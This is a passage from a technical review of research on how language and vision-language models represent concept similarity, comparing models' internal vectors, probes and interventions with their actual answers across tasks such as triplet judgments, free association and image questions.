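A fairer test would have the same people and the model do all three tasks twice. Researchers could then correct each coherence score for unreliability and compare the model with the whole range of individual people's scores. Even for people, little is known about how far different similarity tasks measure the same thing, according to *What does perceived similarity measure?*, which compares eight of them.

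### Tests on newer models

A search found no study that repeated the three-task comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. Later work by some of the same researchers has mostly used one task with many models or many instructions. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* tested 77 models, but only on triplets. Studdiford and colleagues also used only triplets in their study of kind and size, though they cite the 2023 result as a fundamental difference between people and models.

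*From Associations to Activations* gave eight models the same two tasks on 5,000 nouns. In one, the model picked the two words most related to each noun from a list of 16. In the other, it gave five free associations for each noun. The study compared the results of each task with the models' internal vectors, but not with the results of the other task. The researchers have released all 17.5 million trials, so others could calculate how closely the two tasks agree within each model.

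Comparisons between tasks would need to allow for how much information each task provides. The lists eventually paired every noun with every other noun, whereas free associations could be any words, so two nouns often had few responses in common. Similarities based on free associations are therefore noisier, even if the model draws on the same knowledge for both tasks.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) is the closest thing to a new test of coherence, and it suggests the opposite of the 2023 study. Its current version includes GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. It compared two kinds of answer about emotions. People and eight models first rated imagined situations on 17 dimensions, such as pleasantness or effort. They then rated how strongly each dimension distinguished two emotions, such as happiness and pride. A coherent rater should give the highest ratings to the dimensions on which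 their earlier ratings of the two emotions differed most.

The rank correlation between the stated and actual differences averaged .24 to .55 for the models and was highest for Gemini 3.7 Flash. It was .06 (not significantly different from zero) for the pooled human data and .02 for individuals.

This doesn't show that models have more coherent concepts than people, because the second task asks people to explain what distinguishes their emotions, and the paper suggests that they may lack the introspective access to do so. The individual score is especially weak evidence because each participant rated 30 situations spread over 15 emotions. That is about two per emotion, which is far too few to show which dimensions separate the emotions.

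When the researchers added human-sized errors to the models' situation ratings, at least 84% of each model's advantage remained. But they left the models' second set of answers unchanged, while the human answers in that set were averages of only about five people per pair of emotions. Still, recent models' answers fitted together moderately well on this pair of tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that language models answer incoherently across tasks.

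### How prompts can change the answers

Suresh and colleagues' explanation assumes that different answers come from different underlying structures. A model could also give different answers because it uses the same internal components more strongly for one prompt than for another. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found evidence for this on simple tasks such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite.

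Yang and colleagues compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that only give examples of it. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at giving opposites for the same words varied by up to a factor of four between prompts. To find out why, the researchers examined the model's attention heads, the parts of each attention block that carry information from one token to another. They translated each head's output into the words it promoted most. For prompts about capitals, some heads promoted words like "cities", which describe the task rather than the answer. The researchers call these lexical task heads.

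In the instruction-trained version of the model, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for both kinds of prompt. The researchers then tested whether the heads affect the answers:

1. They recorded the heads' average output on prompts that specified the task, either by instruction or by example.
2. They inserted that output, at various strengths, while the model processed a prompt with no task in it, such as just the name "Japan".
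3. They measured how often the model now gave the right answer.

Accuracy rose by similar amounts regardless of which kind of prompt supplied the output. The heads were also more active on prompts that led to correct answers, and strengthening the heads corrected some of the failures. In those cases, the model already contained the information needed to answer correctly, but the original prompt hadn't activated the task strongly enough.

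Other failures came from competing tasks. In one prompt, the examples matched Siri with Apple and a North Korean missile with North Korea, and the model had to complete the pair for the Bluesmobile, a car from a film. The intended answer was the car's maker, Dodge, but the model answered "America" because the missile example also fits the task of naming a product's country.

Something similar could explain GPT-3's ratings. Asking for a rating from 1 to 7 might only weakly activate the task of judging similarity, or might also activate another task, such as judging how often two words occur together. The triplet prompt could then get better answers from the same knowledge. This is speculative, because Yang and colleagues didn't study similarity judgments or GPT-3. Their two kinds of prompt also asked for the same answer, while ratings and triplet choices are different kinds of answer.

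Some mechanisms also differ between prompts. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) studied function vectors, which are activations that make a model perform a task when inserted into another prompt. The vectors from instructions and from examples depended on different but partly overlapping sets of heads. Yang and colleagues accept this finding and regard lexical task heads as a separate mechanism. Those heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so mechanisms that depend on the prompt could account for much of the rest.

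Researchers could run the same kind of experiment on similarity judgments in a model whose activations are available. They would find heads that are active when the model chooses well on triplets, then strengthen those heads while it rates pairs. If the ratings moved towards the structure from the triplets, weak activation would be a good explanation for the mismatch. If the heads had no effect on the ratings, or the two tasks used different heads, it would be more plausible that the model organises its concepts separately for each task.

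## How closely a language model's answers match its own internal vectors

A language model computes its answers from its activations, but concept similarities measured from the two may still differ. Researchers have checked how well they agree in two ways. Linhardt and colleagues scored both against human judgments, while *From Associations to Activations* compared models' answers directly with their own vectors. The first method doesn't measure how closely answers and vectors match each other, because both can match people equally well and still disagree on many items.

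### Scoring vectors and answers against people

Linhardt's study took its human judgments from *The Three Terms Task* (Borghesani, Armoza and colleagues, 2023). At least 17 people judged each anchored triplet, and many of the triplets were hard. For more than half of them, the answers from 14 sets of older, fixed word vectors had been split nearly evenly.

Linhardt's group extracted vectors from 32 models by giving each model one word at a time. They asked the question in words only to the 15 instruction-tuned models, and averaged the scores over three runs with the options in random order. They counted a reply that was neither of the two words as a mismatch. The internal scores below come from each model's best layer.

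| Instruction-trained model | Vectors | Answers | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | .80 | .44 | 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | .78 | .57 | 1% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | .79 | .70 | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | .79 | .79 | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | .80 | .48 | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | .81 | .69 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .82 | .82 | 0% |
| Gemma2-2B | .79 | .70 | 1% |
| Gemma2-9B | .82 | .83 | 3% |
| Minitron-4B | .78 | .67 | 7% |
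| Phi-3.5-mini | .77 | .78 | 3% |
| OpenELM (four models) | .77–.81 | .00 | 100% |

The internal scores hardly depended on model size, but the answers improved a lot in larger models. Across the 11 models that usually replied in the right format, the internal scores and the answer scores correlate at only about .17, so knowing how well one of these models' vectors matched people would help little in predicting how well its answers did.

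A model's answers can score low for different reasons. The OpenELM models scored zero because they almost never replied in the required format. Qwen-2.5-0.5B nearly always used the format, but its answers were slightly worse than guessing, even though its vectors matched people on 80% of the triplets. Most models also scored close to zero when the researchers used the short question that people had seen, without format instructions, because their replies didn't fit the scoring rules.

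*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) also found that larger models answer more like people. It compared how 20 people and five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, rated 766 words. The models' size rank, from 1 to 5, explained about 16% of the variation in how well they matched individual raters. The larger models were mostly newer, so better training could account for some of this effect.

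Small models' vectors may do well on these triplets because simple word statistics are enough. Borghesani and colleagues report that most of their fixed word vectors agreed with people far less often than guessing would, in one case on only 13% of triplets. All 12 sets of vectors that covered the words "ship", "deck" and "courier" placed "ship" closer to "courier" than to "deck". The most likely explanation is that most of the distances were reversed in the analysis. If so, the vectors that scored 13% agreed with people on up to 87% of triplets, more than any language model in the table.

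The average person agreed with the majority on 82% of triplets, so the best models reached the level of a typical person. The noise ceiling is higher, though, because a model that always picked the majority's word would score 100%. A model at 82% still picks the less popular word on almost one triplet in five, and its vectors and its answers may differ from the majority on different triplets.

### Whether the vectors limit the answers

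Linhardt and colleagues suggest that internal alignment may be an approximate upper bound on behavioural alignment. On this view, a model's answers can match human judgements less closely than its vectors do, but not much more closely. This fits the small models well, since their vectors seem to contain information about word meaning that the models can't use to answer questions.

Two models in the table, Gemma2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini, violate the bound by one percentage point each. With 2,539 triplets, the standard error of each score is about 0.8 points, so these exceptions could easily be due to chance.

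However, the comparison favours the vectors. Their score comes from the best of many layers, which inflates it somewhat, while the answers came from one prompt. The scoring also counted unusable replies as mismatches. Among usable replies alone, Gemma2-9B's answers matched people's about 86% of the time, Qwen-2.5-7B's 81% and Phi-3.5-mini's 80%, each higher than the score for the model's own vectors. These figures may be slightly too high if the unusable replies were mainly to hard triplets. Still, they give little reason to think that the vectors limited how well the more capable models' answers matched people's.

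An appendix reports a much larger exception. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's reasoning) scored .71 with its vectors and .80 with its answers, even though 7% of the answers were unusable. Linhardt's group let this model write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, and they speculate that a model that can reason at length has less need for vectors that are easy to decode. They also note that its base model had specialised in mathematics, which could have affected the vectors. A fairer test would use the same model with and without reasoning.

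There is also no mathematical reason why the cosine similarity of two words' vectors should limit the answers. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector shows whether something is an animal and the second whether it has to do with cats:

| Word | Vector | Cosine similarity to "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | 1 |
| rat | (2, 0) | .89 |
| meow | (0, 1) | .45 |

The rat is closer to the cat by cosine similarity. If the question makes the model rely mainly on the second coordinate, the model will answer "meow", as most people do. The vectors already contained the information, but cosine similarity gave too much weight to the first coordinate. A real upper bound would have to cover everything the model can compute from its activations, including those that arise while it reads the question.

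The suggestion is therefore best treated as a rule of thumb for small models that answer immediately. A larger model, or one that reasons first, might answer as people do even if its internal score is low.

### How equal scores can hide disagreement

Qwen-2.5-7B scored .79 with both its vectors and its answers. This doesn't show that the two readings usually picked the same word. Here are ten invented triplets with two options each, where A stands for whichever option people preferred:

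| Triplets | People | Vectors | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | A | A | A |
| 7–8 | A | B | A |
| 9–10 | A | A | B |

The vectors and the answers each match people on eight of ten triplets, but they match each other on only six. If they had missed on the same two triplets, they would have matched on all ten, because each triplet has only two options. Two scores of 80% are therefore compatible with anywhere from 60% to 100% agreement.

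More generally, if the readings match people on shares a and b of the triplets, and a + b is at least 1, their agreement with each other lies between

a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|

Ignoring the few unusable answers, Qwen-2.5-7B's scores are compatible with its vectors and answers agreeing on anywhere from 58% to 100% of the triplets. Unequal scores are more informative because they rule out complete agreement. Qwen-2.5-0.5B's scores were so far apart that its vectors and answers can't have agreed on more than 64% of the triplets.

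Some agreement is due to chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give a formula for the agreement to expect if two systems' errors are unrelated:

expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

With two scores of 80%, this is .64 + .04 = 68%. They then measure how far the observed agreement exceeds the expected value:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

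The result is 1 if the systems always err together, 0 if their errors are unrelated, and negative if they tend to err on different items. The ten triplets give (.60 − .68) / .32 = −.25. Geirhos and colleagues found that image-recognition networks made very similar errors to one another. But on line drawings and on images whose shape and texture conflicted, the networks' errors overlapped with people's hardly more than chance would predict.

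Linhardt's group collected both readings on the same triplets, so calculating how often the two gave the same word would be easy, but their paper reports only how often each reading matched people's choices.

### Comparing answers directly with vectors

*From Associations to Activations* compared the answers of eight instruction-trained models with their internal vectors, using 5,000 common English nouns. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters. They chose related words from lists (forced choice) and gave free associations. Each noun was the cue for 313 lists, which together included every other noun once, and for 126 rounds of free association.

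The researchers turned the answers from each task into a similarity matrix, much as others have done with people's free associations. They put the counts in a table with a row for each cue and a column for each response. To make responses common to many cues count for less, they replaced each count with log[P(response given the cue) / P(response overall)], or zero if that was negative. They then compared the rows by cosine similarity.

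Suppose "animal" makes up 5% of a model's responses to "dog" but only 1% of its responses overall. Its weight in the row for "dog" is log 5, or about 1.6. A response that is no more common for "dog" than for other cues gets a weight of zero.

Unusable answers were less of a problem here than in Linhardt's study. The models followed the forced-choice rules on 85% of trials at first, and on 96% after the researchers repeated the instructions and allowed another attempt.

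The researchers took each noun's vectors from the models' hidden states in four kinds of text: a question about the word's meaning, the instructions for each of the two tasks, and 50 natural sentences from the web, whose vectors they averaged. They centred the vectors and, at every layer, used RSA to compare them with the answers. The correlations below are averages over all layers, models and kinds of text, so none is inflated by selecting the best layer. The last column shows how many of a word's five nearest neighbours in the vectors were also among its five nearest in the other source.

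| Compared with a model's own vectors | Mean correlation | Shared nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors of the seven other models | .74 | 51% |
| The model's forced choices | .43 | 20% |
| FastText | .20 | 15% |
| The model's free associations | .18 | 18% |
| BERT | .11 | 16% |

Forced choices matched the models' vectors much better than fastText did, so the answers carry some information about the vectors. The two measures shared some broad structure, but a correlation of .43 is modest for two measures of the same model, and on average they agreed on only one of a word's five nearest neighbours.

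The mean correlation across layers also varied by model and kind of text, from .08 for Qwen-2.5-7B with natural sentences to .55 for Gemma2-9B with the forced-choice instructions. In Linhardt's study, the same Qwen model's vectors and answers matched people equally often. The two studies used different words, questions and readouts, so they don't measure the same agreement, but the low correlation is a good reason not to infer from those equal scores that the model's vectors and answers match each other.

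### Why other models' vectors were a better guide

Most surprisingly, a model's vectors resembled other models' vectors much more than they resembled the model's own answers. Noise in the answers probably explains part of the gap, since each cue appeared with each candidate only once. But for noise to explain the whole gap, the forced-choice matrix would need a reliability as low as about .34, the value at which correcting for unreliability would raise its correlation to .74. The study doesn't report that matrix's reliability, but repeating the task with different lists would provide an estimate.

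Some of the similarity between models' vectors may also have little to do with concepts. Vectors can reflect how common a word is or how it is spelled, and several models could share these features even if the features never affect a judgment about meaning. The .74 is strong evidence that language models have similar internal geometries, but only part of that geometry may matter for answering questions about similarity.

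The researchers then tested whether a model's answers help predict the similarity of its word vectors beyond what other models' vectors can predict. They fitted a regression on 80% of the words and tested it on pairs of the remaining words. Using only the vectors of fastText, BERT and the other models, the regression explained 56.9% of the variance on average. Adding the model's own answers raised this to 58.7%, and nearly all of the gain came from forced choice.

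That is only about 4% of the variance that the other predictors had left unexplained. The gain is small because most of what the answers reveal about the vectors also appears in other models, not because the answers are unrelated to the vectors. The answers added more in some cases, including 15.9 percentage points for Gemma2-9B with natural sentences.

Forced choices differ between models. A simple classifier given one word's forced-choice similarities to 1,000 other words could identify which of the eight models had produced them 99.96% of the time, compared with 58.7% for free associations and 12.5% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the answers reflect each model's particular vectors, because a model could also be identified by a response bias, such as favouring words near the start of a list.

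The researchers propose forced choice as a way to study models whose vectors aren't available. For these eight models, though, averaging the vectors of other models would have given a much better estimate. It is unknown whether that also works for much larger, closed models. For such a model, it may be best to start from the open models' vectors and use its answers to look for differences.

These results are also only correlations. To show that a model's internal geometry shapes its answers, researchers have to change the activations and see how the answers change. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues do this for other tasks in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*.

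### How the surrounding text moved the best layer

When the text focused on the word, as in the question about its meaning or the task instructions, the vectors best matched the model's forced choices about 30% of the way through its layers. When the vectors were averaged over natural sentences, the best match came about 72% of the way through.

A plausible explanation is that averaging over natural sentences mixes a word's different senses with the topics of the texts. "Bank" might appear in one sentence about loans and another about a river, so the average vector would match neither sense. Natural sentences also had a lower mean correlation with forced choices (.35) than the question about meaning (.43) or the task instructions (.46).

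The task instructions worked best. Focusing on the word seems to make the model's vectors cleaner, whatever the researcher compares them with. Vectors from the free-association instructions matched forced choices just as well as vectors from the forced-choice instructions, so the data don't show that the instructions worked by putting the model into the state from which it makes its choices. The match with other models' vectors also rose, from .57 with natural sentences to about .80 with the focused texts.

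Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, reached a similar conclusion using a different test. They measured how well they could predict 58 properties of words from each layer of ten models. Which layers appeared to hold the information depended strongly on how they extracted the vectors, and the final layer rarely gave the best predictions.

### Why free associations matched less well

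The correlation is .43 for forced choice and .18 for free association. Free associations provide sparser data, which alone could lower the correlation, so the gap is not clear evidence that a model uses different concepts when it associates freely.

Both tasks produced a little over 600 usable responses per cue. In forced choice, these were about 610 different words, because each candidate appeared only once. In free association, the models often repeated responses, so the average cue had only about 22 different ones. Each model's table also averaged about 18,600 columns, nearly all of them empty for any given cue.

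A violin and a viola will still share responses such as "music" and "strings". But a violin probably shares none with a hammer or a cloud, so violin–hammer and violin–cloud both get a similarity of exactly zero. The vectors give these two pairs different values, and most pairs among 5,000 random nouns are about as unrelated. Free association therefore can't rank most of the pairs in the correlation against each other.

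Scoring most pairs as zero can greatly lower a task's correlation with the vectors. If a task perfectly identifies the closest 1% of pairs but gives all the others zero, its scores will correlate with the similarities between the vectors at only .27, assuming those similarities follow a bell curve.

Two of the study's results support this explanation. Free associations did almost as well as forced choices at finding a word's five nearest neighbours (18% against 20%), which are the words most likely to share responses with it. The large gap appeared only when the comparison included more distant words. The overlap for forced choice rose to 29% with 200 neighbours, while the overlap for free association was highest with five.

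The researchers also compressed the tables to a few hundred dimensions, which merges responses that tend to follow the same cues, such as "leash" and "bark". Compression improved the match between free associations and vectors but made little difference for forced choices. That improvement would have no obvious explanation if the models had simply used different concepts for free association.

The tasks may still draw on somewhat different relations. The forced-choice instructions were to pick words that were similar or closely related, while the free-association instructions were to give whatever came to mind first. The gap was also wider for abstract nouns (about .3 for words about thought or feeling) than for animals and plants (.15). Abstract nouns might have fewer responses in common, or the relations the two tasks draw on might differ more for these nouns. Randomly deleting forced choices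 until each cue had only 22 left would help test this. If the correlation with the vectors then fell to about .18, sparse data would be enough to explain the gap.

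## Finding out why internal and behavioural readings disagree

When a model's vectors place "rat" closest to "cat" but the model outputs "meow", the mismatch has at least five possible causes. Each would produce a different result in a test that researchers with access to the activations can run.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The reply doesn't fit the format, or the model favours one option | Count unusable replies, ask in both orders and correct for the favoured option | The corrected answers match the vectors much better |
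| The model has the information but doesn't use it | Strengthen the route from the information to the answer | The answers move towards the vectors |
| The prompt makes other features relevant | Read the vectors inside the prompt, and name the relation to judge by | The vectors change with the prompt, and the gap shrinks |
| Later layers override earlier content | Read every layer, then replace or change the late ones | The answer follows the earlier content again |
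| The probe or distance measure finds structure the model never uses | Change that structure in the activations | The answers change no more than after a random edit of the same size |

Several of these explanations can be true of one model. Unused information and irrelevant structure are especially hard to tell apart because editing either may leave the model's answers unchanged. In practice, they differ in whether some small change gets the model to use what the readout detected.

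Most of the evidence comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network called a projector converts them into input for the language model, and the language model writes the answer. Researchers can check what information is available after each step.

### Correcting for a favoured answer

In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) tested text-only models on logic puzzles whose answer was "true", "false" or "unknown". On one set, Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 puzzles, so it got a third right. But a probe, a small predictor trained on the model's hidden states just before it answered, got 83% right.

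To see how much of the gap came from favouring "unknown", they added a constant to each answer's score:

chosen answer = the y with the largest s(y) + c(y)

Here s(y) is the log-probability of answer y, and c(y) is a constant for that answer that stays the same across puzzles. They set the constants so that the model would give the three answers about equally often on a separate set of puzzles, without looking at the correct answers. In one puzzle whose correct answer was "true", the scores were −5.89 for "true" and −3.49 for "unknown". Adding 3.25 to the score for "true" raised it to −2.64, which made "true" the highest-scoring answer.

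The correction raised accuracy from 33.3% to 60.2%, closing about 54% of the gap to the probe. Using each answer equally often can't explain this gain by itself, because assigning the same answers at random would still be right only about a third of the time. For the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, the correction closed only about 15% of the gap, so most of that gap had another cause.

The same correction works for position bias in triplets. If the researcher randomises the order, each position holds the human choice half the time, and a single constant can make the model pick each position equally often. This correction can't remove a preference for particular words.

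### Comparing answers with the image encoder

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared vision-language models' answers with direct readouts of their image encoders. Each of the four encoders was connected to the same language model through a projector, and stayed fixed while the projector was trained. In one task, an odd-one-out test, the model had to find the picture of a different object among three or four. For the readout, the researchers computed cosine similarities between the pictures' vectors and chose the picture least similar to the rest. The table shows accuracy with the encoder DINOv2.

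| Task | Encoder readout | Model's answers | Answers with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |
| Matching a point in two views of one scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Which object is closer to the camera | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Matching art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |

On the odd-one-out task, the model did no better with the pictures than without them. The readout also changed the ranking of the encoders. DINOv2 had the best readout on five of six tasks, but the model built on it didn't give the best answers on any of them.

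To find the part responsible, Fu and colleagues then checked whether the visual information degraded on its way through the model. They repeated the readouts after the projector and at each layer of the language model. The readouts mostly kept working, although some got much worse in the last layer. Degraded features are therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

To test the prompt, they put one, five or ten adjustable vectors in front of it and trained them on 1,000 examples of the task. Training could find inputs that no ordinary wording would produce, so this was a more thorough test than trying a few paraphrases. Accuracy still improved only slightly.

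Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples per task, with the same number of adjustable parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model helped most on most tasks. It also reduced the model's preference for certain answer letters, which had been much the same with and without an image. The main bottleneck therefore seems to be how the language model uses visual information, though a part that is easy to improve by training isn't necessarily the part that failed.

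Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, found a similar gap when models had to name dog breeds. In LLaVA-NEXT, a larger language model hardly changed the encoder's score but improved the answers considerably:

| Size of LLaVA-NEXT | Probe on the encoder | Probe on the language model's output | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 90.4% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| 34B | 91.0% | 51.3% | 49.4% |

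This resembles the pattern across the Qwen-2.5 models in Linhardt's study. But only 0.17% of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA concerned dog breeds. The probe learned from labelled photographs which features go with which breed, and the language model may never have learned that connection. On spatial questions, the answers did better than the probes on the earlier stages, so internal readings don't always do better.

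### Estimating how many errors come from unused evidence

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model answers wrongly even though its vectors contain the evidence for the right answer. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs.

Their probe converts the vectors for an object's part of the image into rankings of words. If "red" ranks above the other colours across enough layers, this counts as evidence for red. A second probe checks whether the model has represented the object itself. Both probes found evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, and the researchers attribute these errors to the models not using that evidence.

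Probes make mistakes, so they also calculated lower bounds. Let m be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence, and n the share in which it finds none after the researchers add noise to the object. They assume that the probe comes up empty at least as often when evidence is truly missing as when the object is noisy. If u is the share of errors with unused evidence, errors with missing evidence make up 1 − u of the total, and the probe comes up empty on at least n(1 − u). That can't exceed m, so

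u ≥ 1 − m/n

For LLaVA, m is .156, and the published bound of 77.5% implies that n is about .69, since 1 − .156/.693 ≈ .775. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

The assumption is the weak point. Suppose the model has represented a leaf but not its colour. The vectors might still favour "green" because leaves are usually green, and the probe would count this as evidence that the model had represented the colour. Noise would hide the leaf and remove this false clue, making n, and therefore the lower bound, too high.

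As a further test, Veikherman and colleagues increased the model's attention to the object's part of the image. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence, compared with 12% of other errors. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three-quarters of the errors with supposedly usable evidence remained. More attention to the right place may not be enough in general, since *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that models' deeper layers often attend to the relevant part of the image even when the answer is wrong.

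### When the model has to compare two things

A model can represent a cat and a rat well without ever comparing them. It has to compare them itself to answer a question about their similarity, but a researcher makes the comparison when computing the cosine similarity of their vectors.

*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) studied this step, so its results are especially relevant to similarity judgments. The model saw a marked item in one image and had to find its match among four candidates in a second image. In one task, the item was a squiggle and the match was an exact copy. In another, the match was the corresponding part of a different object of the same kind, such as the same leg on another animal. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B, where guessing would score 25%.

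| Reading | Exact copies | Corresponding parts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | 41% | 44% |
| Answers corrected for letter bias | 43% | 46% |
| Probe at the position where the model answers | 64% | 43% |
| Readout from the items' known locations | 100% | 60% |

For exact copies, the first and last rows differ by 59 points, but 36 of those points arise because the last readout is given the locations of the items, which the model has to find for itself. Fu and colleagues' point-matching readouts had the same advantage, so their gaps probably overstate how much information the language model could easily have used.

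The model also fails at different stages in the two tasks. With exact copies, the result of the comparison reaches the position where the model answers, but the output reflects only part of it. With corresponding parts, the probe at that position does no better than the model's answers. The image vectors contain the information, but the model makes only a weak comparison.

Zhang traced the comparison to 32 attention heads that carry information from the first image to the second. Spreading these heads' attention evenly over the first image lowered accuracy on exact copies from 41% to 24%, about the level of guessing. The same change to other sets of heads lowered accuracy by at most a few points. On corresponding parts, changing the 32 heads lowered accuracy by only about two points, as expected if the model barely used them for that task.

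Training only the 32 heads raised accuracy on corresponding parts from 43% to 71%, but training randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised it to 68%, so the choice of heads explains little of the gain. The result still shows that a small change can make the model use information it already had.

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) proposes that models use visual detail much better when they can attach a name to it. Zhang compared squiggles with shapes that have names and found that names improved both the models' answers and the probe results at the answer position. The gap between the two stayed nearly the same, within two points for Qwen3-VL-8B. Names therefore help the model make the comparison but don't seem to explain why it leaves part of the result unused.

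### When late layers favour the familiar answer

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, paired normal images with edited versions that changed the correct count, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of 197 normal images but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 cases, it gave the normal count for the edited image too.

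The researchers trained a probe at each layer on the hidden state of the prompt's last token. When the model gave the familiar count for an edited image, probes at some intermediate layer favoured the correct count in 49.8% of cases, or 62.5% for the 7B version. In later layers, the probes increasingly favoured the familiar count. A case counted if any of several layers passed the threshold, so chance may have inflated these shares somewhat.

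Later layers seem to override correct information from earlier layers. To test the effect on the answer, Zhou and colleagues processed the normal image but replaced the last token's hidden state at one layer with the state from the edited image. They then measured how far the scores shifted towards the edited count. Replacing a middle-layer state barely shifted the scores. The shift rose from .07 to .22 at layer 27, almost entirely in that layer's attention block, and reached .30 at the output.

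The swap shows where the last token's state starts to influence the answer. It doesn't prove that later layers override a correct count, because a middle-layer count that the model never uses would also have no effect when swapped. Better evidence comes from replacing layers of the original model with layers from a version fine-tuned on such images. As more layers came from the fine-tuned version, accuracy rose from 11.6% to 65.2%, with the largest gain from the late layers. Replacing only the middle layers raised accuracy to 24.3%. The late layers clearly matter, though mixing layers from two models can itself cause problems.

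### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful probe shows that a predictor of that kind can recover the information from those activations. But the probe may learn the task from its training examples instead of picking up something the model represents. The usual control is to retrain it with shuffled labels. In Yan and colleagues' study, probes trained this way scored 30% to 34%, about chance, so the probes trained on the correct labels had found something related to the answer.

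This control doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. Suppose two coordinates of a hidden state are both +1 when the first option is closer to the anchor and both −1 when the second is. If the model's answer depends only on the second coordinate, a probe that reads only the first will still identify the closer option every time. Setting the first coordinate to zero would make the probe fail but leave all the model's answers unchanged.

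Cosine similarity needs no training, so it can't learn the task from examples, but it can still reflect structure the model never uses. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't detect.

Changing the activations gives stronger evidence because it tests whether the answer depends on them. In Zhang's study, removing the directions that the probe used, or making them up to four times as strong, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the answer did not depend on the signal the probe used. But disrupting the 32 heads had lowered accuracy to about the level of guessing, so the model did use the comparison, apparently through a different signal.

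Interventions can mislead too. A lack of effect may mean that the model has another way to reach the answer or that the edit was too weak. At the layer Zhang edited, even a strong push towards a different letter changed only about 3% of the answers to the exact-copy questions. A large effect can come from damaging the model. When Zhang blocked the heads' attention completely, accuracy on exact copies fell by 17 points, but by only 3 points on the items whose hidden states stayed within their normal range of lengths. Spreading the attention evenly kept nearly all the items in that range and still lowered accuracy by about 17 points, so it is better evidence that the answers depend on the heads' attention.

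An intervention can even improve the answers for the wrong reason. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another:

| Direction | Probe | Answers | Answers with a grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 85% | 82% | 49% |
| Above or below | 94% | 59% | 60% |
| In front or behind | 77% | 31% | 45% |

Strengthening the model's internal signal for "above or below" raised accuracy from 59% to 79% by amplifying a tendency to answer "above", without the model using the image. The gain was almost as large when a grey image replaced the photograph (19 points against 21). The improvement therefore doesn't confirm that the model has knowledge it fails to use, even though the high probe score suggests this.

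For "in front or behind", the model did worse with the photograph than without it. The image was affecting its answers, but making them less accurate. A study that edits activations therefore needs a control for the input, such as removing the photograph, as well as a control for the edit.

### From right answers to similarity judgments

The percentages from these studies don't apply to similarity judgments. Veikherman and colleagues could count wrong answers because a question about a traffic light's colour has a correct answer. But when a model chooses a match for "cat", neither "rat" nor "meow" is wrong. If the model's vectors favour one and it answers with the other, the prompt may have made a different relation relevant, in which case the model didn't ignore any evidence.

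Matching corresponding parts is a fairly close parallel because it requires comparing different things. But even that task had one correct answer for each question, so a model's failure can't be a reasonable difference of opinion.

The tests carry over much better, because most of them measure whether an answer changes when the information does and don't require a correct answer. For words, the equivalent of a blank image is an unrelated anchor. If the model chooses "meow" over "rat" when the anchor is "cat" and also when it is "teapot", the choice is weak evidence about the model's concept of a cat.

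A probe needs labels, and the obvious source is the human majority. A probe with these labels measures how well a model's activations predict what people choose, so a low score on contested triplets could reflect a different but sensible way of judging similarity.

Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by starting with triplets in which one option is clearly the better match. In one from Linhardt's study, the anchor is "waterwheel" and the options are "watermill" and "fingerlike". Researchers can also name the relation they are asking about. Studdiford and colleagues' round objects have known diameters, so a question about size has a correct answer, while an open question about similarity does not. If a model's vectors and answers disagree only on the open question, an unclear relation is a likely cause. If they also disagree on the "waterwheel" triplet, the model probably has trouble with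 the question or the comparison.

### Diagnosing a disagreement step by step

In Linhardt's study, the vectors of the smallest Qwen-2.5 model matched people's choices on 80% of triplets, while its answers matched on 44%. The tests that take the least effort come first, and they don't require access to the activations.

1. **Count the unusable replies.** They made up 4% of the total. Among usable replies the model matched people about 46% of the time, and even if every unusable reply had been a match, the score would have been only 48%. The format therefore explains at most 4 of the 36 points.

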